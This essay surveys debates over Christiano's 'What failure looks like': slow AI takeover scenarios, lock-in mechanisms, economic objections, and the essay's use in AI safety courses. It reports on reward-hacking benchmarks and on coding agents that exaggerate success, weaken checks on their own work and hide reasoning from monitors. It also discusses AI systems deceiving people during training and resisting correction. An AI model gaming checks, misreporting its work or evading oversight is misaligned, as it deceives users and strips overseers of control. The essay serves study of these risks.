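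Carl Shulman added that a few governments could stop the race. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. He concluded that AI that tried to help its users and didn't lie to or murder them would remove most of the risk.

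One commenter tried to find an exception in Critch's "Flash War", in which two countries use AI to detect attacks and threaten each other with annihilation. One country's system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate by themselves or humans retaliate on their advice. The commenter imagined military systems that mostly try to do what their governments want but are bad at bargaining, and sincerely recommend threats that later lead to war. Shulman doubted that governments would give irreversible control to such incompetent systems, and expected an AI powerful enough for the job to forecast the danger reasonably well. The commenter was less sure that leaders would notice the incompetence, since they might see a system do well in other fields and trust it in this one too.

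Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep reducing their control over their technology and its safety until humanity went extinct this century. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below those he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

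Critch described a subculture that comes to value efficient business above everything else. The subculture makes its country richer, and rival countries copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why this subculture would win, when people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared values coordinate better. Christiano then asked for an example, using widget makers in the United States and China. He argued that an American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the cooperation that Critch's argument required. Critch replied that two companies might charge each other less if both gained from it, and he decided to write another post about the confusion.

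The dispute affected what newcomers to the field should work on. Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment research anyway, since they want their systems to do what they ask. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to stop, but he thought a new researcher could do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries might bargain with each other. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story try and fail to make their systems do what they want. He was also sceptical of most of the technical research on cooperation that Critch recommended.

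Rohin Shah summarised both stories in his newsletter and found them quite similar. Critch presented his as a failure of coordination, and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought the stories would no longer seem very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe. He leaned towards thinking that one more technical researcher would be more useful working on alignment, but thought it mattered more which topic the person found interesting. Critch agreed about the two failures and about following one's interests.

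Shah's view fits the details of the stories well. Christiano is right about Production Web as Critch wrote it, because companies that keep producing while their owners suffocate aren't serving their owners. But Christiano's own story depends just as much on competition. At one point in it, people are frightened and still understand enough to shut everything down, but they carry on because no country will stop alone.

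### Seven scenarios side by side

By September 2021 there were so many of these stories that people had trouble telling them apart. Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke, who had restated Part I as a series of claims the year before, compared seven of them. They counted a scenario as an AI takeover if AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition covers even the most peaceful reading of Part I. They found that they could distinguish the scenarios by asking whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

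| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

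"Brain in a box" is the older picture of sudden takeover. The last scenario comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and begins much like Christiano's essay, with AI spreading through the economy. One system then buys more computing hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. The scenario shows that a single system could still take control after a gradual start.

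Three of the scenarios have identical entries in the table. Clarke and Martin separated them by imagining a "sensory window" through which an AI sees the world during training, like a huge set of camera feeds together with human feedback and statistics such as unemployment. Training favours systems that make this view look good. In Part I, the window is large and detailed, so even powerful systems have trouble making the view look good without leaving the world fairly pleasant for people. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the window is smaller, and the machines eventually find it easier to take over the cameras. In Production Web, it shows little except output and excludes human approval.

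A smaller window makes the outcome worse. Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that the machines in Part I would leave some humans alone. They thought this much less likely in Christiano's second story, and in Production Web they saw extinction as the only likely outcome. The point of no return also comes sooner, because the machines don't first have to become clever enough to fool a detailed set of sensors. People get more warnings, though, since more accidents happen outside the window, where training doesn't discourage them.

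The comparison makes it much easier to see how the stories relate, but Part I may not belong at the mild end. Christiano had named some crude measures in Part I, such as reported crimes, and had told Shulman in 2019 that a robot takeover would follow after perhaps a year. Production Web also fits awkwardly. Clarke and Martin listed it as an outer alignment failure, which is how Christiano saw it, and left competition out of the three main questions. Critch, however, had wanted to draw attention to the process that would replace people, regardless of which systems carried it out.

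In these stories, competition also explains why people don't stop deploying the machines. A story with more frequent and more serious accidents needs stronger pressure to keep people going. Production Web therefore needs the strongest competition of the three, as well as the worst goals.

In a follow-up post, Martin, with Clarke's help, also asked how far people can correct misaligned systems with small fixes as problems appear. If such fixes always work, there is no catastrophe. If they never work, early accidents keep getting worse, and people may stop before the systems become too powerful. Martin considered the middle case the most dangerous, which is the one in Christiano's second story. Fixes that work on weaker systems make people confident enough to hand over more control, and by the time the fixes stop working, the systems are too powerful for people to take it back.

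## Whether a slow failure would happen and last

The failure stories of 2021 assume that AI will make pursuing bad measures far more harmful than it has been so far, and that people won't be able to undo the damage once they notice it. Both assumptions come from Part I of *What failure looks like*, and readers questioned them from the start.

### An old problem

Tobias Baumann called the essay's concerns perennial and asked why AI should make them worse. People already chase whatever is easy to measure, especially inside organisations. Organisations also already seek influence, and societies usually keep them in check to some degree.

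Christiano replied that machine learning mostly refers to a few technologies that either try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do the one they predict will work. Both approaches need some way to score results. He thought overcoming this weakness would in some real sense mean solving alignment. This is a good answer to Baumann's hope that general intelligence would be enough, because a system can understand a goal and still pursue the score it was trained on.

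Another commenter proposed searching over the measurements too, trying many and keeping whichever generalises best. Good results would be harder to fake on many measures at once, but somebody would still have to judge which measure had generalised. A third commenter half expected people to solve Part I by default, since more capable AI could also strengthen human reasoning.

History gives Baumann some support. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the arguments for AI risk, observed that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and optimised them ever harder, while life has kept improving. This is strong evidence that optimising proxies isn't usually disastrous, but weaker evidence against Part I, because throughout that time people ran the institutions and could change the measures when they went wrong.

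Zvi Mowshowitz thought the essay might describe current events. He blamed existing machine-learning systems for greatly worsening problems that were already quite bad. He also saw a mild form of Part II in algorithms that gain influence, because people then pay attention to them, which gives them more influence. He asked what anyone should do next if the failure has already happened. The blogger niplav had a similar intuition after watching many acquaintances lose much of their attention to the internet, but hadn't researched it and wanted somebody to measure the decline.

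### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In December 2019, the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky made the historical case in more detail, starting with the mathematician George Dantzig. In the 1940s, Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best mix of quantities under a set of limits. He had access to early computers through the US military and decided to let one plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever it recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to choosing his food by common sense.

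Grue_Slinky argued that people apply every new method as widely as they can, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there, mostly without large-scale harm. Someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget love, honour and justice, which nobody can calculate. Since then, people seem to have used computers for the problems they wanted to solve and kept valuing all three.

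Grue_Slinky further objected that companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of 2019, with no particular sign of Part I unfolding. Grue_Slinky also questioned why Christiano had singled out measurability. A country's economic output is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred data points, so deep learning can't do much with it. One could equally worry that AI will favour problems with enormous datasets, or problems that don't require understanding cause and effect, and invent a failure story for each.

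One commenter replied that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no historical precedent. The same commenter expected deep learning to overcome its other weaknesses eventually, and thought the one most likely to remain was its failure to do what people mean instead of what they measure. This reply answers the point about evidence a little too easily, since a theory that predicts visible trouble only at the end is hard to test beforehand.

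A better reply was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, and he could refuse to drink the 500 gallons of vinegar it recommended. The systems in Part I act by themselves, and their mistakes are subtler. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake, but the equivalent error in a plan for a whole economy might take years to find.

This second commenter cited social media as evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change its users, because people with more extreme views are more predictable and so easier to please. If so, one of the first such systems with much influence over the world failed almost immediately. But the commenter added that, according to the AI scientist Yann LeCun, Facebook had changed this some time before. Russell's mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from it how many people became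 more extreme as a result, and Facebook's change would be an example of people repairing a bad proxy.

### Agents who grow rich

Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear doesn't fit the large economics literature on agency failures, the problems that arise when someone pays an agent to help them. Agents usually know more about their own work than their employers do, so they can sometimes shirk or take a little extra. Economists call what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to hire them an agency rent. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that capable AI would extract rents so large that people would end up catastrophically worse off than without it.

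In February 2020, Tom Davidson and a co-author compared this objection with the economic research and asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents. He said he didn't, and that rents of ordinary size would be enough because they make AI systems collectively richer. Humans, until then the only superpower, would have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict.

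People could grow richer by hiring AI and still lose most of their share of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 100 units of wealth and hand most of their work to AI. Decades later they have 300 units, and the AI systems have built up 700 by saving and investing small rents. No employer lost by hiring an AI, but people's share of all wealth has fallen from 100% to 30%. They would be in a weak position if they and the AI systems ever wanted the same land or energy.

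Davidson and the co-author concluded that economics can help estimate how large the rents will be but can't predict what agents will do with them. If an employee spends their wages on a gun and shoots the employer, the harm to the employer is severe but isn't an agency rent. They still thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano had written in the essay that people would be getting richer "for a while".

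The research also covers few situations like the one in Part I. After an extensive search, Davidson and the co-author found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the agent. Results often depend on small details of the model, and most models assume somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubted that institutions could enforce contracts against powerful AI.

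Hanson's objection therefore doesn't refute Part I, but it shows that the size of the rents matters a great deal. Hanson and Christiano agreed that AI systems would get rich through rents, so if the rents are tiny, the systems will have little to accumulate. Rents tend to be higher when work is complex and hard to monitor. Competition lowers them, and competition among AI systems could be fierce because they are easy to copy. Davidson and the co-author originally wrote that the literature confirmed that AI agents would earn some rents. After Wei Dai questioned this, they changed it to say that AI agents could earn some.

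### Cheating that people can still catch

There is now much more evidence of AI systems gaming measures than Grue_Slinky could have found in 2019. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

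TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. Gray Swan also warns that small rates of cheating add up, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent with 100 chances a day would cheat nearly once a day at the lowest rate and about 63 times at the highest.

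These percentages depend heavily on the tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. The rankings also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for honesty in Gray Swan's test, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second in CheatBench, at 39%.

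The tests support the early steps of Part I. Developers train models on proxies, and many models learn to pursue the proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that this also happens outside tests. In ordinary coding sessions, agents have exaggerated their success to users and weakened the checks on their own work. When developers close one route to cheating, agents often look for another. If developers use a monitor of a model's written reasoning in training, the model can learn to hide its reasoning while still cheating. This is close to what Christiano feared in his warehouse example.

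Part I also requires the problem to grow as AI improves, and the evidence for that is less clear. Rogero found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but the results are mixed on whether they cheat more often. The large gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

The tests can't show whether a society would fail in the slow way Part I describes. Gray Swan can count cheating because its testers know what an honest solution looks like, but Part I is about goals that nobody can check this way, such as passing laws that will be good for the country in thirty years. At the moment, a customer who learns that one model cheats in half its runs can switch to another, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that publishing the figures will make companies compete on safety. Part I predicts that this kind of correction will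 eventually stop working.

### Why people might not turn back

Clarke noticed in 2020 that the essay said little on this point. In the Part I scenario, AI doesn't directly cause human extinction, so the scenario on its own is an existential catastrophe only if people get stuck in a bad world. Clarke called this lock-in and proposed five mechanisms that could cause it.

Collective action problems arise because a company or government that gives up AI falls behind those that keep it. Clarke's example is a US police chief who realises that software for predicting crime is biased against people of colour. Nobody knows how to design software that is reliably fair, and hiring staff to think the problem through is expensive. If the chief stops using the software, reported crime will probably rise and the chief's career will suffer. Rohin Shah wasn't sure the example worked, because if the choice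 was between biased software with less crime and biased humans with more crime and higher costs, people might prefer the software even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this, but would also count the risk of setting a precedent for using such systems later, when they could do more harm.

Regulatory capture makes reform even harder, since the people who profit from AI will oppose limits on it. Clarke cites the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted new rules.

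It will also be unclear whether anything is wrong. People who think the world is fine can point to rising figures, while those who disagree may have only a vague sense that life could be better. People find it even harder to act together on a problem when they disagree about how serious it is.

All of this explains delay, and Clarke thought dependence and opposition could make the delay permanent. As an example of dependence, he imagined research suggesting that electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but they wouldn't give up electricity. Dependence on AI could be deeper because human skills would disappear. A society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly machines will probably close most of its medical and law schools to save money.

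Opposition comes from the AI systems, which might manipulate people into being satisfied or resist changes that would lower their scores. How far they go depends on how general they are. A police system that only has to minimise complaints by the end of the day has no reason to spend years persuading the public that complaining is useless, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, cut funding for research into better AI and undermine leading reformers. Clarke was more hopeful about a world of limited systems, but Vanessa Kosoy doubted such a world would last. Long-term planning on open-ended problems brings large economic, political and military gains, so everyone has a reason to build systems that can do it.

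Christiano named similar obstacles in his interview with Filan. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who want to stop delegating to it have no comparable alternative. AI workers that outnumbered humans ten to one could also take over "the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else".

### From muskets to confiscation

Clarke looked for the mechanisms in three historical cases, and found a different combination in each.

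| Precedent | Mechanisms at work | What made it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Collective action, regulatory capture, ambiguity | Physical changes to the climate |
| The adoption of farming | Collective action, dependency | Larger populations and lost hunting skills |
| The colonisation of New Zealand | Collective action, ambiguity, opposition | British power |

New Zealand is the closest match. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools in exchange for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales made the Māori collectively worse off, because more land brought more settlers, who could come to dominate an economy based on farming. Clarke writes that in 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in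 today's money.

For a while it was hard to tell whether the British presence was bad for the Māori. Most early contact was peaceful, trade made the Māori richer, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British no longer needed Māori goodwill. They broke agreements about how they would use the land they had bought, confiscated more under an 1863 law, and fought the New Zealand Wars. By 1872, the British had great influence over the country's future. Clarke describes Māori values since then in almost the same words that Christiano used for human values at the end of Part I.

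Climate change is similar in some ways. Electricity companies profit from burning fossil fuels, and any company that stops alone will lose business to the others. According to Clarke, five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying to weaken EU climate laws. Scientists didn't reach a consensus on the cause until the 1990s, and some people still deny that there is a problem. But if people finally agree to cut emissions, the remaining difficulty is physical, whereas by the time the Māori wanted to stop the loss of their land, they had an opponent who wanted it to continue.

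Shah thought the New Zealand comparison fitted surprisingly well, and he considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in. The comparison also makes Part I look less like a story about measures. The British pursued their own aims rather than a clumsy proxy for what the Māori wanted, and they eventually had the power to impose those aims.

Clarke expected lock-in to be more likely with AI than in any of his precedents. AI-generated misinformation might divide people's attention too much for them to act together, even if it convinced nobody. Unlike farming and industry, an economy run by AI would not need human workers. He was less certain about the effect of speed. People might have done more about climate change if it had happened faster, but a fast enough change leaves no time to respond after the first warning. On balance he thought speed was probably harmful, because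 institutions move slowly even when alarmed. He suggested that researchers describe the early warning signs in advance so that people would recognise them.

### Can it last without a struggle for power?

A critic on the Alignment Forum later argued that none of Clarke's mechanisms produces a permanent catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI also seeks power. Collective action problems and ambiguity exist today, and the critic saw no reason for them to be much worse in a few hundred years unless AI makes them worse on purpose. The critic also argued that regulatory capture is a problem of companies with bad values, which intent alignment wouldn't solve, and that opposition from AI systems is power-seeking by definition.

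The critic replies that dependence explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using bad AI. Social media companies, for instance, would be hard to abolish, but changing what they do is much easier. YouTube's recommendations at first maximised clicks, and YouTube later changed them to learn from users' feedback.

Clarke's farming example can help test this. He cites evidence that early farmers had more epidemics, more physical strain and a poorer diet than hunter-gatherers, though researchers disagree about some of it. Going back was almost impossible, because hunting couldn't feed the larger population. So a technology with no aims of its own can trap people for thousands of years. But although the farmers were stuck with farming, they could still try better crops and methods. The critic's distinction therefore holds up fairly well, although "not permanent" could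 still mean a very long time.

Christiano agreed with the critic that the catastrophic versions of Part I are a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he saw as the main route to lock-in. Without power-seeking, pursuing the wrong measures might still stop people from using AI for hard problems that give no quick feedback, such as improving government. He considered that a missed opportunity, similar to the failures of the education system, but not an existential risk in itself.

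This means Part I needs more than the premise that AI will make bad measures worse, which is plausible and has some evidence behind it. For a catastrophe to last, the systems also have to resist correction, and whether they will is much the same question that Part II raises. Clarke's other mechanisms still matter because they could keep people from acting until the systems are strong enough to resist. Anyone who shares Andrew Critch's view that competition is a cause in its own right will be less convinced that power-seeking is necessary.

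### How bad would it be?

Clarke also found that people who worried about Part I didn't agree on what the locked-in world would be like. He listed four possibilities:

- Much worse than today: people become vastly less powerful than AI and slowly die out, as many insects have.
- Worse than today: AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
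- Better than today: people keep some influence, but can use only 1% of the resources that a space-faring humanity might have had.
- Much better than today: people correct the proxies along the way until they capture much of what matters, and live fairly good lives, though they still miss out on part of those resources.

He thought Christiano had the third in mind, but didn't see why it was the most likely. The commenter who had answered Grue_Slinky about the 90% threshold pictured something close to the third, in which everyone alive leads a great life but humanity has lost more than 99% of the future's potential value. When this commenter described that picture to about six people interested in AI safety, none of them shared it, and all of them imagined ordinary life getting worse.

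Donald Hobson, replying to Clarke, expected the end to be much worse, although people might live through decades of decline first. He argued that almost any simple goal, pursued hard enough, leads to a world without people. For example, an AI whose goal was accurate weather forecasts would do best by freezing the Earth, because frozen weather is perfectly predictable. Hobson didn't think humans could defend even a tiny share of the world's resources against systems like that.

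Clarke suggested looking at human institutions that already pursue measurable targets. The pressure on academics to publish does some harm, but good research continues and there may be no better system. CompStat, the police system behind New York's doubtful crime figures, might have done more harm than good. Crime fell, but other successful policies began at the same time and may deserve some of the credit. Human institutions at least have checks and balances and some common sense, and Clarke wasn't sure AI systems would have either.

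Christiano doesn't have to choose a single picture because he measures harm as the expected share of humanity's potential that is lost. He told Filan that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse, which already includes the chance that nothing goes wrong. If people failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth. He added that humanity can't take many 20% losses. Five in a row would leave about a third of its potential.

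By this measure, Clarke's third world is a 99% loss, even though everyone in it might be happier than people are now. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today would call it a success. Much of the disagreement about how bad Part I is comes from this difference in values, which no forecast of AI could settle.

In February 2024, another LessWrong writer argued that the essay doesn't describe an existential risk. They put the chance that either part would lead to an existential catastrophe at less than 0.1%. Their reasons were that no AI in the essay could take over alone, each would run only a small part of the world, they would have different goals and mostly wouldn't cooperate, and companies would introduce them years apart. The writer expected that if an AI-run factory used up too much oxygen, protests and lawsuits would come long before anyone suffocated, and that isolated peoples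 in the Amazon would survive even if technology failed everywhere else. They concluded that ordinary regulation of how people use AI, like the EU's AI Act, would deal with the danger better than alignment research.

Commenters disagreed strongly. One replied that protests about oxygen would help only early on, while people still controlled the media and the government, and that AI systems would later settle such questions among themselves. Another pointed out that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to, and put the chance of extinction in the essay's scenario at about 90%. Others objected that the writer had read Part II as a series of accidents, when it describes an intentional takeover.

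The writer conceded that the essay was about more powerful AI than they had assumed, and became less confident about any upper limit on the risk. They still thought extinction unlikely, because different systems would hold each other back. If an AI chief executive endangered the air supply, an AI journalist would have a great story and an AI policymaker would write new rules. This is a reasonable hope if the journalist is trying to find out the truth, but a newspaper would probably train it on some measure of success, such as what readers like, so it could have the same fault as the chief executive.

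One commenter also objected that a society could survive but be permanently stuck in a terrible state. The writer replied that counting everything suboptimal as an existential risk would include everything wrong with the world. That reply was too quick, because the post had used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which covers permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Clarke's second world would be a good example of such a dystopia.

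## How the essay reached newcomers, and the evidence that it changed their picture

The people who argued about lock-in and robot armies knew *What failure looks like* well, and many of them already worked on AI risk. Beginners were more likely to meet it as a twenty-minute reading assignment. The essay's place in courses, guides and reading lists is fairly easy to trace, but its effect on how beginners pictured catastrophe is much harder to determine, because nobody seems to have asked them what they imagined before and after reading it.

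### Twenty minutes in week 3

The essay probably reached newcomers mainly through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that a group of effective altruists in Cambridge began running in 2021. Richard Ngo, who had debated Part I with Christiano that January, designed the curriculum. Participants read for eight weeks and met weekly for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. By late 2021 a single cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

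Ngo made the essay a core reading in week 3, on threat models. Researchers use threat models, which are specific stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe, to decide what to work on. In the early 2022 version, the essay came first that week, and Ngo introduced its halves as two threat models, one about outer misalignment and the other about inner misalignment. The other core readings were an extract by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on why AI progress might suddenly speed up, Christiano's overview of alignment research, and a text on AI systems that deceive people during training. The week before, participants had read a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on why almost any goal would give an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

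Ngo kept the essay as a core reading in the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that preceded the February 2023 course, but moved it to second place, after Muehlhauser and Salamon. In the early 2022 version, the essay described the catastrophes, and a sudden speed-up in AI progress was a reason people might fail to prevent them. A participant could easily have taken the essay for the course's main account of how things go wrong. A year later, the speed-up was one of three threat models, and Christiano's essay supplied the other two, which might lead to catastrophe before the speed-up happened.

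One exercise compared the influence-seeking systems of Part II to companies that seek profit. Ngo asked what stops companies from behaving catastrophically, and which of those safeguards would also work on AI. The question resembles the objection he posted under the essay, that powerful systems might police each other. The optional readings included both failure stories from 2021, which he introduced as scenarios motivated by serious coordination failures. Critch would have agreed with that description, but Christiano had used the term "alignment failure" in his title.

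Ngo, who designed the course, made *What failure looks like* a core reading despite his doubts about it. He had found Part II too vague when he reread the essay.

Ngo had a practical reason to use the essay. In late 2021, the organiser of RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt to build an AI safety course, asked why the Cambridge course was working so much better. The reason seemed to be that Cambridge used existing texts, while RAISE had tried to write its own. Ngo replied that he hadn't had time to write many new materials, and that he had thought about what would have most helped his past self. A free essay that took twenty minutes to read and required no mathematics suited such a course well.

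### From required to optional

Other groups then copied the course. An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List* credits the Cambridge syllabus for all of its content. It covers threat models over two weeks. Christiano's essay and the text on deceptive AI are the only required readings in week 3, and Critch's story is required in week 4. In August 2022, a local meetup for LessWrong readers held its own "Week 3" on AI threat models and linked to the essay. When Lawsen published *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* in 2023, a commenter promised to add it to a university group's syllabus next to Christiano's essay, which was evidently already there.

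The essay is optional in most later syllabi. BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic startup that trains people to work on AI safety, lists it as optional in Unit 3 of its 2023 governance course, Unit 2 of its alignment course and Unit 1 of its technical course. But the essay is on the main reading list in Unit 4 of BlueDot's introduction to transformative AI, where participants have 80 minutes for it and three other readings. BlueDot reports on the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

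MATS, a programme for people who want to become alignment researchers, also made the essay optional. The relevant part of the *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* (2024) is about what could make AI more dangerous than malicious humans. The main reading is a 14-minute excerpt from Bostrom's chapter on the "cognitive superpowers" an AI might have, and Christiano's essay is a 10-minute extra. The essay gets more attention in the discussion questions than its optional status suggests. These include whether Christiano's picture is plausible, which assumptions it depends on, and what a world of fast AI progress would look like if some of them were false. Another is whether the benefits of AI that can get people anything they can measure might outweigh the drawbacks.

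Redwood Research, which studies how to keep misaligned AI under control, recommends the essay in its *AI Futurism Reading List*. The essay appears alongside much newer material on AI systems that scheme against their developers, including *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast. Redwood starred some of its recommendations, but not this one.

| Course or list | Place of the essay | Some of the readings beside it |
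|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | Core, week 3, first | Intelligence explosion, deceptive AI |
| Ngo's next version | Core, week 3, second | Intelligence explosion, "weird" failures of machine learning |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* | Required, week 3 | Deceptive AI |
| BlueDot Impact, governance, 2023 | Optional, unit 3 | Goals that generalise wrongly |
| *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, 2024 | Optional | Bostrom on cognitive superpowers |
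| BlueDot Impact, alignment | Optional, unit 2 | *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* |
| BlueDot Impact, technical | Optional, unit 1 | Reward hacking, multi-agent risks |
| BlueDot Impact, introduction | Main list, unit 4 | *Deadly by Default* |
| Redwood Research | Recommended, no star | Scheming, *AI 2027* |

Local groups that copy these lists also pick up the change. TAISI, a group in Toronto, says the curriculum for its fall 2025 fellowship is almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment course, one of the courses that make the essay optional.

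Some of the newest courses teach gradual failure mainly through other texts. Week 4 of the 2026 course run by MAIA, a group at MIT, was on threat models, covering bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and the gradual disempowerment of humans. The core readings don't include Christiano's essay. They explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek power, the part of the older argument that Bostrom made famous. For gradual failure, MAIA recommends a more recent text, *Gradual Disempowerment*.

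The essay's ideas may not have lost ground even though it is required reading less often. Most courses can now choose from several introductions to the same subject, some by people who had read Christiano, and a beginner can absorb his argument from these without seeing his name. This makes his own contribution harder to isolate. For example, a student who took BlueDot's technical course in 2025 wrote notes titled *Technical AI Safety*, which describe how humanity could lose control slowly through decisions to delegate that each make sense locally, with no single catastrophic event. That is very close to Part I of the essay, but the student calls it gradual disempowerment.

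### Two hundred links

By May 2025, more than 200 pages linked to *What failure looks like*, according to a list on one copy of the essay. The count includes posts, comments and some texts that appeared on two sites. Several of the pages were meant for beginners, including LessWrong's "Welcome & FAQ!" of August 2021 and a course on existential risk from August 2022. Also in August 2022, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, linked to the essay in its profile of AI as a global problem, and an Italian translation followed in January 2023. In November 2022, DeepMind researchers presented their review of existing threat models in two posts, both of which linked to the essay.

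The list also includes *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* and the post arguing that the essay doesn't describe an existential risk. A link may be a recommendation, an objection or a passing mention. Even when a long guide recommends the essay, it is hard to tell how many readers followed the link. Most of these pages were also on sites whose regular visitors had probably already heard of the essay.

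### A beginner's map of the field

Reused wording is better evidence of the essay's influence than a link, because a writer has to have absorbed something to reuse it. Neel Nanda had spent a few confusing months trying to get into alignment research when he started writing a guide for people in the same position. He spent about 20 hours on the draft of *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* and showed it to around 20 people, but published only part of it and abandoned the rest.

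Nanda sorted much of the field's work by the threat model behind it, and described three that he considered most prominent:

1. **Treacherous turns.** An AI with the wrong goals deceives people until it is strong enough to take over. He credited this to Bostrom and to Yudkowsky's early writing.
2. **You get what you measure.** People give AI simple proxies, such as economic output in place of human prosperity, and then find that they can't correct them. He took the name and the argument from Part I of Christiano's essay.
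3. **Coordination failures.** Many people get powerful AI at about the same time, existing institutions stop working, and humans get caught in the crossfire. He credited this to Critch.

Nanda is probably the clearest case of a newcomer whose thinking was shaped by the essay. He named a whole class of risk after Christiano's heading and explained it in his own terms, using climate change as an example of partial lock-in.

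But the older picture still comes first in the list, with the longest explanation, and Nanda calls it the classic case. He also assumed that his readers had already read an introduction such as *Superintelligence*, and he could present Part I alongside Bostrom's story. Part II isn't listed by name, and its main ideas, deception during training and an eventual turn, are in the entry credited to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This makes some sense if Part II is Bostrom's story with more AIs, but a reader of the guide would learn only half of what Christiano had proposed.

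The guide also separates Part I from power-seeking AI more sharply than Christiano does. The critic who argued that a slow failure can't become permanent unless AI seeks power was objecting to this same separation, and Christiano agreed. As with the Vox article, the version of the essay that spread most widely was the gentler half on its own.

### What established readers thought of it

LessWrong's members reviewed the posts of 2019 in a vote that ended early in 2021. Arnold and Habryka (2021), in *2019 Review*, report that 88 people evaluated 116 posts. The moderators gave more weight to the votes of the 61 people who had at least 1,000 karma, the points that members award to each other's writing. Those 61 voters ranked Christiano's essay first, ahead of the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the work that first set out the problem of inner misalignment. The moderators used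 the results to help choose posts for a book of the year's best.

Arnold and Habryka found little correlation between the vote's results and the karma that posts had received, so the vote measured more than old popularity. People still thought highly of the essay almost two years after it appeared. But anyone with 1,000 karma had been writing on the site for some time, so the vote reflects the judgement of people who were no longer newcomers.

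Their written comments are more informative than the ranking. niplav had read *What failure looks like* only half a year before reviewing it, after seeing references to it in several places, "mostly as a newer, better alternative" to stories of sudden takeover. This is the most direct testimony that people were recommending the essay as a replacement for the older picture. niplav later cited it many times, mostly to explain how apps that compete for people's attention are already a version of Part I. But niplav is one relatively late reader, and doesn't say what they had expected AI catastrophe to look like before.

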